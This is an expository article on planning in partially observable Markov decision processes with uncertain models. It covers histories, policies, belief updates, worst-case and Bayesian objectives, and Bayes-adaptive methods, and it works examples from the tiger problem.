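# Planning with a hidden state and an uncertain model: policies from histories to action distributions

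## What is being planned, and what is uncertain?

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means choosing in advance how to act over a series of steps to maximize the total reward. This is harder when the planner cannot see the state of its environment, which is often the case. For example, a robot in an office building passes corridors that look alike, and a maintenance engineer sees what a machine produces but not the wear inside it. The planner may also not know the probabilities that describe how the environment behaves, such as how often the robot's wheels slip when it tries to turn. The most general plan it can then compute is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything it has seen and done so far.

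The standard model of a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It goes back to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information*, a technical paper for IBM's Nordic Laboratory (1964) that was later published in a journal (1965). Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) treated the case where only a finite number of steps remain, with machine maintenance as its example. The work belonged to operations research until Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994) offered it to AI researchers as a formal basis for planning problems. Recent papers still cite the same three researchers' longer account, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*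 (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), for the definitions.

### From visible states to hidden ones

A POMDP builds on the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the planner always sees the state. An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. For each state s and action a, T(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. "Markov" means we assume that once we know the present state and action, the earlier past adds nothing to our prediction of the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If the past matters, a modeller can include more of it in the state, which makes the model larger. The paper's running example is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. An MDP can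 easily represent a move to the next room that might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. But the robot can tell whether mail is waiting only when it is in the mailroom, so it doesn't always see the full state, as an MDP requires.

A POMDP takes away the view of the state and puts observations in its place. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, write it as a tuple:

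(S, A, Z, T, O, R, b, γ, H)

Here S, A, T and R are as before, and Z is a finite set of observations. If action a leads to state s′, the observation function O gives the probability distribution O(s′, a) over what the planner then observes. The starting state follows the distribution b. The horizon H is the number of steps over which rewards count, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

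A run begins in a state s₁ drawn from b and hidden from the planner. At each step t the planner takes an action aₜ and earns rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ). The state then moves to sₜ₊₁ with the probabilities in T(sₜ, aₜ), and the planner receives an observation zₜ with the probabilities in O(sₜ₊₁, aₜ). The *value* of a way of acting is the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … up to step H. With a finite horizon, γ may equal 1, so that the rewards are added without discounting. With an infinite horizon, γ must be below 1 to keep the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discounted total as the expected total reward in a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step.

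An MDP is the special case in which the observations are the states and O always gives the true one. If Z instead has a single member, the planner learns nothing along the way, and its plan is just a fixed sequence of actions. Definitions vary in their details. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lets each state produce one fixed observation. This loses no generality, because a modeller can move the noise into a larger set of states.

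The tiger problem is the field's best-known small example, and Kaelbling and colleagues give its rules in full. The documentation of a POMDP solver for R credits the problem to their 1994 paper. The planner faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The planner can open a door or listen.

| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | The tiger afterwards | What the planner hears |
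|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Stays where it is | The correct side with probability 0.85, the wrong side with probability 0.15 |
| Open the left door | −100 | +10 | Behind either door with probability 0.5 | Left or right with probability 0.5 each, wherever the tiger is |
| Open the right door | +10 | −100 | Behind either door with probability 0.5 | Left or right with probability 0.5 each, wherever the tiger is |

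The problem has two states, three actions and two observations, and opening a door resets it. A planner that listens twice, hears the tiger on the left both times and then finds the reward behind the right door earns −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Opening a door at random earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so a planner with a single step and no information should listen, even though it will never use what it hears.

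### Histories and policies

A *history* is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. Before step t it is (a₁, z₁, …, aₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁), and before the first step it is empty. In the tiger problem, each step can extend a history in six ways (three actions times two sounds), so over four steps the planner might have to act after any of 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 histories.

A history includes states only if the planner can see them. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish the system trajectory, the true sequence of states and actions, from the observable history. Rewards depend on the trajectory, but the planner can base its choices only on the history. When every state is visible, the two are the same, and a history has the form s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. When the states are visible but the transition probabilities are unknown, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) treats such a history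 as evidence about the probabilities.

The history usually excludes rewards as well, though the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) conditions on actions, observations and rewards. The difference disappears if the modeller includes the reward in the observation. It hardly matters in the tiger problem, because a loss of 100 reveals only where the tiger was before its position was randomly reset.

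A *policy* is a function π: (A × Z)* → Δ(A) that maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. The star means sequences of any finite length, and Δ(A) is the set of all probability distributions over A. A policy is like a table with a row for every history and a column for every action, where each row adds up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues use a narrower definition that assigns a single action to each history, and Kaelbling and colleagues use one in which the action depends on the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states that the planner derives from its history.

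Policies can be random in different ways, and the differences will matter later.

- A *deterministic policy* puts probability 1 on a single action after every history. "Listen twice; if both sounds agree, open the other door; if they disagree, listen again" is a deterministic policy for three steps of the tiger problem.
- A *mixed policy* makes one random draw before the start, which selects a deterministic policy, and follows that policy throughout. The planner might toss a coin and, on heads, follow the rule just given and, on tails, listen at every step. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, describe the draw as a private random seed that the policy may keep and reuse.
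- A *behavioural policy* draws a fresh random action at each history. After one sound from the left, the planner might listen again with probability 0.9 and open the right door with probability 0.1. This is the general form π defined above, and "policy" without qualification means this kind.

### Chance, hidden states and unknown models

Even a planner that knew the tiger was on the left could not be sure what it would hear next, because under the model each sound has a 15% chance of being wrong. The tiger's position is already fixed, but the planner does not know it. The planner might also doubt that sounds are 85% accurate, in which case it does not know which model is correct.

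Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, call uncertainty aleatoric if it is intrinsic to the environment and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. For example, an autonomous car accelerated several times with the same force will reach a slightly different speed each time, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If we know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car would resolve it. Hidden states are harder to classify. Badings and colleagues count partial observability due to measurement noise as aleatoric, whereas *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) counts uncertainty about the state as epistemic. The terms chance, hidden state and unknown model avoid this ambiguity.

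A POMDP represents chance and hidden states through the probabilities in T, O and b, but it does not account for the possibility that those probabilities are wrong. This matters in practice because they often come from limited data or from experts, and Badings and colleagues note that the best policy is usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

### Three ways to state what the planner does not know about the model

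V(π, M) is the value of policy π when M is the true model. If M is known, the planner looks for the policy that maximizes V(π, M). If M is unknown, the objective depends on how we specify what is known about it.

The planner may have a *prior over models*, a probability μ(M) for each model it thinks possible. It then maximises the expected value under the prior:

maximise over π: the sum over M of μ(M) · V(π, M)

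When there is a continuum of models, an integral replaces the sum. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) builds the Bayes-adaptive POMDP on this idea. Its hidden state includes the unknown transition and observation probabilities, so the starting distribution covers them too.

The planner may instead have only a finite list of candidates M₁, …, Mₙ with no probabilities attached. If the candidates are POMDPs with the same actions and observations, and one of them is the true one throughout, the list is a *multi-environment POMDP*. Its objective is

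maximise over π: the minimum over i of V(π, Mᵢ)

The inner minimum is the *worst-case value* of the policy. Bovy and colleagues (2025) give an example from conservation, where several experts on an endangered bird disagree about parts of the model and nobody has grounds for preferring one expert. Giving each expert equal weight would be an arbitrary prior, and Brice and colleagues object that a policy can do well on average under such a prior and still do badly in one of the candidate models. Bovy and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case also has a weakness, because the minimum depends on the experts' choice of units unless they state rewards on a common scale. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) stress that multi-environment POMDPs are not a subclass of POMDPs, because the definition includes no distribution over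 the candidates.

The third possibility is a continuous *uncertainty set* U, commonly a range for each probability. A POMDP with such a set is a *robust POMDP*, and its objective has the same shape:

maximise over π: the minimum over M in U of V(π, M)

The ranges limit each other because probabilities must add up to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first state's probability must be at least 0.6, since the second's is at most 0.4. Such ranges often come from estimating each probability from observed frequencies and adding an error margin. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes the minimisation as the work of an opponent called *nature*, which picks the probabilities to the planner's disadvantage.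 In the formula above, nature picks once, before the start, but other versions let it pick again along the way.

The tiger problem shows how much the choice of objective can matter. Kaelbling and colleagues also consider a version in which listening is right only 65% of the time. Suppose there are three steps and no discounting, and the planner does not know whether listening is right 85% or 65% of the time. One deterministic policy from the list above listens twice and opens a door only if the sounds agree. At 85% accuracy, both sounds are right with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they disagree with probability 0.255, so the policy is worth −2 + 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 2.72. At 65% accuracy, it is worth −10.48. Listening three times is worth −3 at either accuracy.

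A planner whose prior gives good hearing a probability of 0.6 expects 0.6 × 2.72 − 0.4 × 10.48 = −2.56 from the first policy, so it prefers that policy to listening throughout, which is worth −3. Below a probability of about 0.57, it prefers listening throughout. A planner that has only the two candidates and no prior compares the policies' worst cases, −10.48 and −3, and listens throughout. A planner that has the whole range from 65% to 85% does the same, because the first policy loses value steadily as hearing gets worse, so its worst case is still at 65%.

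A policy can also be scored by something other than its average or minimum return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) assumes visible states and treats the unknown transition probabilities as random variables. It scores a policy by applying a risk measure, a function that can give bad outcomes extra weight, to the policy's uncertain return. Several earlier objectives for unknown models correspond to particular choices of risk measure.

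### Planning is not learning

All these objectives start from models that are already specified. For a single POMDP, Kaelbling and colleagues define the task as finding the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics and rewards. Dobson and colleagues likewise assume that the planner is given the starting distribution, the transitions, the observation probabilities and the rewards. A planner given a prior over models or a set of models has less information, but it can still plan without interacting with the environment.

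In reinforcement learning, the learner starts without the model. It acts, observes the result and adjusts. Q-learning, the classical example given by Badings and colleagues, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state and sometimes tries a random action to learn more. Such trials can be expensive, and on a real robot or patient they can do harm.

The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. Before the first step, a planner with several candidate models can compute a policy that will respond to evidence about which model is true. Ross and colleagues designed their framework to learn the model, track the state and choose actions in one calculation. In the tiger problem with uncertain hearing accuracy, a run of contradictory sounds suggests that hearing is poor, and a policy that takes the whole history as input can act on that evidence.

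## Why does the best action depend on the whole history?

Suppose for now that the planner has a single POMDP and that every probability in it is correct. In the tiger problem, when one step remains and the planner has just heard the tiger on the left, whether it should open the right door depends on what it heard earlier.

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door | Best last action |
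|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen (−1) |
| Right, then left | 0.5 | −45 | Listen (−1) |
| Left, then left | about 0.97 | about +6.7 | Open the right door |

After one "left", opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two sounds are both correct with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225, so after two "left"s the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening the right door has an expected reward of about +6.7. If the earlier sound came from the right instead, the two sounds cancel out and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. When the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right door on the last step beats listening only if 10p − 100(1 − p) is more than −1, which means p must be above 0.9.

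The latest sound is "left" in all three rows, so a rule that looks only at the latest sound treats them alike. Over three steps, the best such rule is to listen throughout, which earns −3, while the best policy that uses the full history earns 2.72 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about their office robot, which under such a rule would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily poor compared with the best one.

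### Turning a history into a belief

The planner can keep a belief b, where b(s) is the probability of state s given the history, and update it at each step instead of working through the whole history again. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(z | s′, a) is the probability of then observing z. After action a and observation z, the planner updates b in two steps.

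1. Prediction. The action may have changed the state, so the planner computes b̄(s′) = the sum over s of T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).
2. Correction. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of s′ is proportional to b̄(s′) times the probability of z in s′. So b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / P(z | b, a), where P(z | b, a), the total probability of z, is the sum of O(z | s″, a) · b̄(s″) over all states s″.

When the planner listens, the tiger stays where it is, so only the correction step changes the belief. When the planner opens a door, the prediction step moves the belief to 0.5, and the correction step leaves it there because the sound that follows is equally likely wherever the tiger is. The prediction step is easy to leave out by mistake. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, correct an earlier version of their own algorithm that omitted it. In the tiger problem, a planner with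 this bug would keep a belief of 0.97 after opening a door. It would then value opening the same door again at +6.7, when the true value is −45.

The policy does not appear in the update. The probability of a given history together with a given sequence of states is the product of the probability of the starting state, a T and an O for each step, and the policy's probability for each action taken. Since the policy depends only on the history, its factors are the same for every sequence of states and cancel when we divide by the probability of the history. The planner therefore needs to know which actions it took, but not how it chose them.

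The agent needs to know its past actions as well as its observations. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. The robot starts on one of the three ordinary squares with equal probability. If it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probabilities that it is in squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. If it moves west twice without seeing the goal, they are 0.900, 0.095 and 0.005. The observations are the same in both cases, but the robot should now go west in the first case and east in the second.

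A planner that randomises has to record its past actions as well as its observations, because it can't reconstruct those actions from the observations alone. A planner with a deterministic policy could, so recording them would be redundant.

### Why the belief can replace the history

If two histories h and h′ lead to the same belief b, they are interchangeable. To show this, we define a continuation as a rule for all the remaining steps, which maps what the planner does and observes from now on to a distribution over its next action.

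1. Fix the current state s and a continuation κ. By the Markov property, the probability of any future sequence of states, actions and observations depends only on s and κ, and not on how the system reached s.
2. The planner doesn't know s, so the probability of that future given h is an average: the sum over s of b(s) · P(future | s, κ).
3. This sum contains b but not h, so it is the same for h′. The expected reward from here on is therefore the same too.
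4. Every continuation that the planner could follow after h is also available after h′, and it is worth the same there. So a continuation that is best after one history is best after the other.

Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the result for beliefs to Åström's 1965 paper.

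Over four steps of the tiger problem, the planner might have to act after any of 259 histories, but these lead to only seven different beliefs. The belief depends only on how many more times the planner has heard the tiger on the left than on the right since it last opened a door, and over four steps that number lies between −3 and 3. For example, hearing "left, right, left, left" gives the same belief as hearing "left, left". Kaelbling and colleagues find that when the horizon is unlimited and rewards are discounted, the best policy is to listen until the planner has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the door on the other side. If listening gives the correct side only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

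The count is a sufficient summary that is simpler than the belief. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions that a sufficient summary must meet. Together with the next action, it must determine the expected immediate reward and the probabilities of its own next value. The belief always meets both conditions when the model is known. Sinha and Mahajan mention certain machine-repair problems as another case where a summary simpler than the belief is sufficient.

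A policy can depend on more than the belief, but this does not improve it and may make it worse. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that a language model may choose differently after two histories with the same belief, only because the two logs are worded differently. In their experiments, which included the tiger problem, a separate program computed the exact belief. A language model that saw only this belief earned more reward and decided more consistently than language models that did not see it.

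### Planning over beliefs

The planner always knows its own belief, so it can treat the belief as the state of a new problem, the belief MDP, in which nothing is hidden. The belief MDP has the same actions as the original problem. The reward for action a in belief b is the sum over s of b(s) · R(s, a). After observation z, which has probability P(z | b, a), the next belief is τ(b, a, z), the result of the update above.

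If the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so this reward is the true expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that it still looks strange, because the planner seems to earn something just for believing that it is in a good state.

Let Vₖ(b) be the highest expected reward with k steps left, and let V₀ be 0. Then the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs, applies:

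Vₖ(b) = maximum over a of [ the sum over s of b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · the sum over z of P(z | b, a) · Vₖ₋₁(τ(b, a, z)) ]

We can check the value of 2.72 for three steps of the undiscounted tiger problem by working backwards from the last step. With one step left, a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left is worth 6.68, and a belief of 0.5 is worth −1. With two steps left and a belief of 0.85, a planner that listens hears "left" with probability 0.745, which raises its belief to 0.97, or hears "right", which returns it to 0.5. Listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.72, while opening the right door and then listening is worth −7.5. With three steps left and a belief of 0.5, listening is worth −1 + 3.72 = 2.72, while opening a door is worth −47.

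With a finite horizon, the planner also has to know how many steps are left. At a belief of 0.97, it should open the door if this is the last step. If two steps remain, it should listen once more, which gives an expected total reward of 6.62, compared with 5.68 for opening the door and then listening.

### What the value function shows about information

The belief MDP has infinitely many states even when the POMDP has only two, since a belief can be any probability from 0 to 1. What makes the problem manageable is the shape of V. A deterministic plan for k steps has some expected reward α(s) for each starting state s. From a belief b it is worth the sum over s of b(s) · α(s), which is a linear function of b. There are only finitely many such plans, and the best value at each belief is the value of the best plan there:

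Vₖ(b) = maximum over plans of the sum over s of b(s) · α(s)

The tiger problem has 27 deterministic two-step plans. Only five are needed to achieve the best value at every belief, and all five begin with listening.

| After listening once | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | Best when the belief in "left" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door whatever the sound | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |
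| Open the left door after "right", otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen again whatever the sound | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Open the right door after "left", otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Open the right door whatever the sound | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

The two rewards in each row make up an alpha-vector, which exact planning algorithms compute. The expected reward of each of the five plans is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and V₂ is the highest of the five lines at each belief.

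A maximum of linear functions is convex, so its value at an average of two beliefs is never more than the average of its values at those beliefs. In the tiger problem, the value function is high at both ends, where the planner is nearly sure, and low in the middle. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968) dealt with the convexity of the loss function, and *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) established the piecewise linear form. With an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses convexity to guide deep reinforcement learning on belief MDPs.

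Convexity also shows that information without a penalty never lowers the planner's expected value. Before an observation, the planner has the predicted belief b̄. Afterwards it has one of several corrected beliefs, whose average, weighted by the probabilities of the observations, is b̄. By convexity, the average value of the corrected beliefs is at least the value of b̄. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a shorter argument. A planner with extra information can still follow any policy that ignores it, so its best policy is at least as good as it would be without the information.

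The value of information depends on whether it can change the action. Suppose one decision remains and the planner may first hear one more sound without losing any reward. At a belief of 0.85, the extra sound raises the expected reward from −1 to 4.72, so it is worth 5.72 and the planner should accept a reward of −1 to hear it. At a belief of 0.5, the sound is worth nothing, because it would move the belief to 0.85 or 0.15 and the planner would still listen on the last step in both cases. Two such sounds at 0.5 are worth 5.72, though, so a planner that valued each sound separately would never start listening for information.

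### Why one known model never calls for randomness

If a mixed policy draws the deterministic policy σᵢ with probability wᵢ, its value is the weighted average of the values V(σᵢ), the sum over i of wᵢ · V(σᵢ). An average can't be higher than its largest entry, so at least one of the deterministic policies does at least as well as the mixture. In the three-step tiger problem, a coin toss between the best policy (2.72) and listening throughout (−3) has an expected value of −0.14.

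*Randomness for Free* (2010) gives the proof for behavioural policies, which draw a fresh action at each history. The idea is to make all the draws in advance.

1. Before the start, draw a number xₜ between 0 and 1 for every step t, uniformly and independently.
2. At step t, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each action, with lengths equal to the probabilities that the policy π gives those actions after the current history. Take the action whose segment contains xₜ.
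3. Each action then has exactly the probability that π gives it, so the possible runs have the same probabilities as under π.
4. Once the numbers x are fixed, the action depends only on the history. The result is a deterministic policy σₓ.
5. The value of π is therefore the average of V(σₓ) over all the possible draws, and at least one σₓ does at least as well as π.

*Randomness for Free* proves this for the probability of reaching any kind of goal, even with infinitely long runs and countably infinite state spaces. The same averaging works for expected rewards. Sinha and Mahajan explain the result with Kuhn's theorem from game theory, under which mixed and behavioural policies perform equally well if the planner remembers everything.

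Suppose a planner listens first, then opens the door opposite the sound with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with the best policy. If it listens after opening a door, its expected reward is −1 + 0.9 × 3.72 − 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.60, compared with 2.72 without the random choice. Randomising does no harm when two actions are equally good. At a belief of exactly 0.9 on the last step, listening, opening the right door and any mixture of the two are all worth −1.

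A planner with one known model therefore doesn't need a rule as general as one from histories to action distributions. A rule from beliefs and steps left to single actions is enough. The proof assumes that the planner maximises a single expected value and has full memory, so randomising can be necessary only when at least one of these assumptions fails. Limited memory can be enough to make the result fail. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that random choices can partly make up for missing memory. Maximising the worst-case value breaks the assumption of a single expected value, because the worst-case value is a minimum over several expected values.

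### When the belief is not enough

The belief can replace the history only if the planner computes it with the correct model. Suppose the planner assumes that listening is correct 85% of the time when the true figure is 65%. After two sounds from the left, it calculates a belief of 0.97 and an expected reward of +6.7 for opening the right-hand door. The true probability is 0.4225/(0.4225 + 0.1225), or about 0.78, and the true expected reward is −14.7.

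A wrong starting belief is less serious than a wrong T or O. Golowich and colleagues prove that the error from a wrong starting belief shrinks exponentially on average, as long as very different beliefs always lead to noticeably different probabilities for the next observation. But their proof requires the T and O in the update to be correct, and a wrong hearing accuracy distorts every update the planner makes.

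A belief over the states can also be insufficient because the model leaves out something that matters. Hauskrecht notes that this happens when observations or actions take effect with a delay. Suppose each sound in the tiger problem arrived one step late. Two planners could then have the same belief about the tiger, even though only one had just listened and still had an informative sound on its way. The modeller can fix this by including the delayed sound, or any other relevant part of the past, in the state.

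If the planner doesn't know which of several models is correct, a single belief isn't enough, even if it is calculated perfectly, because, as Brice and colleagues point out, each model needs its own. The histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.97 if hearing is 85% accurate and 0.78 if it is 65% accurate. But the first history is about 1.4 times as likely with good hearing as with poor hearing, while the second is about 1.3 times as likely with poor hearing. A planner that kept only its beliefs about the tiger would lose this evidence about its own hearing.

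## What changes when the planner has probabilities for the possible models?

If the planner has a prior over models, it can treat the true model as part of the hidden state. The problem then becomes a single, larger POMDP, and the results for a known POMDP apply to it.

### The model as part of the hidden state

Given models M₁, …, Mₙ with the same states, actions and observations, and a prior μ over them, each state of the larger POMDP is a pair (s, i), where s is a state of the environment and i is the index of the true model. Each run starts by drawing i from μ and then s from the starting distribution of Mᵢ. After that, i stays fixed, and the transitions, observations and rewards follow Mᵢ. The planner sees neither s nor i.

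The value of a policy π in the larger POMDP is the sum over i of μ(i) · V(π, Mᵢ), which is the expected value under the prior that the planner set out to maximise. Every probability in the larger POMDP is known, so some deterministic policy is optimal, by the same averaging argument as for a single model, and a planner with a prior has no reason to randomise. Because these probabilities are known, the planner can also replace its history with a *joint belief* about the pair (s, i), which has one entry for each combination of a state and a model.

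### A microphone that may be wired backwards

Suppose the planner in the tiger problem hears through a microphone that may be wired backwards. It hears the correct side with probability 0.85 if the wiring is normal and 0.15 if it is reversed, and it gives each wiring a probability of 0.5. In this version the planner also sees its rewards, so whenever it opens a door it finds out where the tiger was.

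The planner listens once and hears "left". Before the sound, each combination of tiger and wiring had probability 0.25. The planner multiplies each of these by the probability of hearing "left" for that combination, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| | Normal wiring | Reversed wiring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
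| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the sound, the tiger is still equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wiring is still equally likely to be normal or reversed, but the two unknowns now depend on each other. If the wiring is normal, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and if it is reversed, the tiger is on the right with probability 0.85. A planner that kept only the separate probabilities for the tiger and the wiring would lose this dependence and treat the sound as worthless.

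The planner now opens a door and finds that the tiger was on the left. It keeps the top row of the table and rescales it, so its belief that the wiring is normal rises from 0.5 to 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. A planner with separate beliefs of 0.5 about the state and the model would have to assume 0.25 in each cell, so its belief about the wiring would still be 0.5 after seeing the tiger. The sound was evidence about the wiring, but the planner could use it only once it knew where the tiger had been. The history and the joint belief both preserve that evidence, while separate beliefs lose it.

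Averaging the two models into one would lose the correlation between successive sounds. Under either wiring, two sounds in a row agree with probability 0.745. With the averaged accuracy of 0.5, they would agree only half the time and listening would be useless.

The planner in this example can learn the wiring only because it sees its rewards. Listening alone would never reveal the wiring, because swapping left and right while also reversing the wiring leaves the probability of every sequence of sounds unchanged. Ross and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise whenever a planner learns transition and observation probabilities together from an uninformative prior, without observing rewards. Several models may then explain the observations equally well, and the planner can settle on one that predicts observations correctly but rewards incorrectly.

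### Exploration without a bonus

Until the planner opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side no matter what sounds the planner has heard, so the first opening has an expected reward of −45. That opening also teaches the planner about the wiring. Once it knows the wiring, a reversed microphone is as useful as a normal one.

Whether the planner should ever open a door depends on how much it values later rewards. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.95, listening forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. If the wiring were known, the best policy would be worth about 19.4 from a fresh start. So even if the first opening revealed the wiring for certain, it would be worth at most −45 + 0.95 × 19.4, or about −26.6. Since that is less than −20, the planner should listen forever, which means it never learns how the microphone is wired.

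With a discount factor of 0.99, listening forever is worth −100 and the best policy with known wiring is worth about 106, so opening a door could be worth up to −45 + 0.99 × 106, or about 60. The planner should first listen several times, because more sounds make the opening more informative about the wiring. After hearing "left" three times in a row, finding the tiger on the left raises the belief in normal wiring to about 0.995.

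In both cases the planner maximises only expected reward under its prior. It explores when the expected gain in later reward from the information exceeds the immediate reward lost by exploring. *Better Optimism By Bayes* similarly notes that "explore" and "exploit" are only our interpretations of actions in this setting.

Methods that use less computation need another way to encourage exploration. One approach plans with the average model and adds a reward bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) report that early behaviour with such methods is very sensitive to the exact bonus. Another approach, Thompson sampling, draws one model at random from the current belief at each step and takes the action that would be best if that model were true.

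*Better Optimism By Bayes* gives a simple case where Thompson sampling does badly. The planner starts in the middle of a row of 2x + 1 squares and knows that there is a reward at one end, but not which end. It learns more only by reaching an end. Thompson sampling tosses a fair coin at every step, so it needs x² steps on average to reach an end. The best policy under the prior picks a direction and keeps to it, which takes x steps. The first toss does no harm because the two directions are equally good at the start, but tossing again at every later step causes the loss.

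### Counting as a way to store a belief about the model

If an unknown probability can take any value, the planner can't list the possible models in a table. Instead, it usually stores its belief about each unknown distribution as a list of counts. Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002) developed procedures for the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, the case where the states are visible. Ross and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Richard Bellman's 1961 work on adaptive control.

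The planner keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) for each state s, action a and possible next state s′. For each s and a, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Its average probability for s′ is φ(s, a, s′) divided by the total count for s and a. The planner learns by adding 1 to the count of each transition it sees. For example, a robot that starts with 9 counts for a successful move and 1 for a failed one expects to succeed with probability 0.9. One failure lowers this to 9/11, or about 0.82. If the robot had started with 90 and 10, one failure would lower it only to about 0.89. A larger total count means the planner is more confident in its estimate.

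The state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP is the pair (s, φ). Nothing in it is hidden, because the planner sees every transition and can do the counting. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, φ) = maximum over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · the sum over s′ of p(s′) · V(s′, φ′) ]

where p(s′) is the average probability just described and φ′ is φ with 1 added to the count for (s, a, s′). The use of an average probability here is legitimate, unlike in the microphone example, because the counts change after every step and carry the evidence forward.

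The counts can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states. The planner can reach only finitely many of them over a fixed horizon, but that number grows exponentially with the horizon. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the exact problem intractable and approximate it with simpler problems of choosing between slot machines, which can be solved efficiently.

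When the states are hidden, the planner doesn't know which transition occurred, so it can't tell which count to raise. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) solves this by making the counts part of the hidden state. A state of the *Bayes-adaptive POMDP* is a triple (s, φ, ψ), where φ holds the transition counts and ψ holds the observation counts. The planner keeps a joint belief over s, φ and ψ.

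In one version of the tiger problem, the planner starts with counts of 5 correct sounds and 3 wrong ones for each side, so it expects listening to be 62.5% accurate when the true accuracy is 85%. Suppose it listens and hears "left". With probability 0.625 the tiger is on the left, and the count of correct sounds for that side rises to 6. With probability 0.375 the tiger is on the right, and the count of wrong sounds for that side rises to 4. The planner has to keep track of both possibilities. Each step can multiply the number of possibilities by the number of states, |S|, so after t steps there may be as many as |S|^(t+1).

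Ross and colleagues prove that a planner can cap the counts and still get arbitrarily close to the optimal value if the cap is high enough, because adding 1 to a large count hardly changes the probability. The capped model is a finite POMDP, but usually still too large to solve. They therefore had the planner look a few steps ahead from its current belief and drop all but a few of the possibilities. In the tiger problem, over 100 episodes that each ended with an opened door, keeping only the two most probable possibilities worked well, and much better than keeping 64 drawn at random. This is encouraging, though only four probabilities in that problem were unknown.

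### Searching with sampled models

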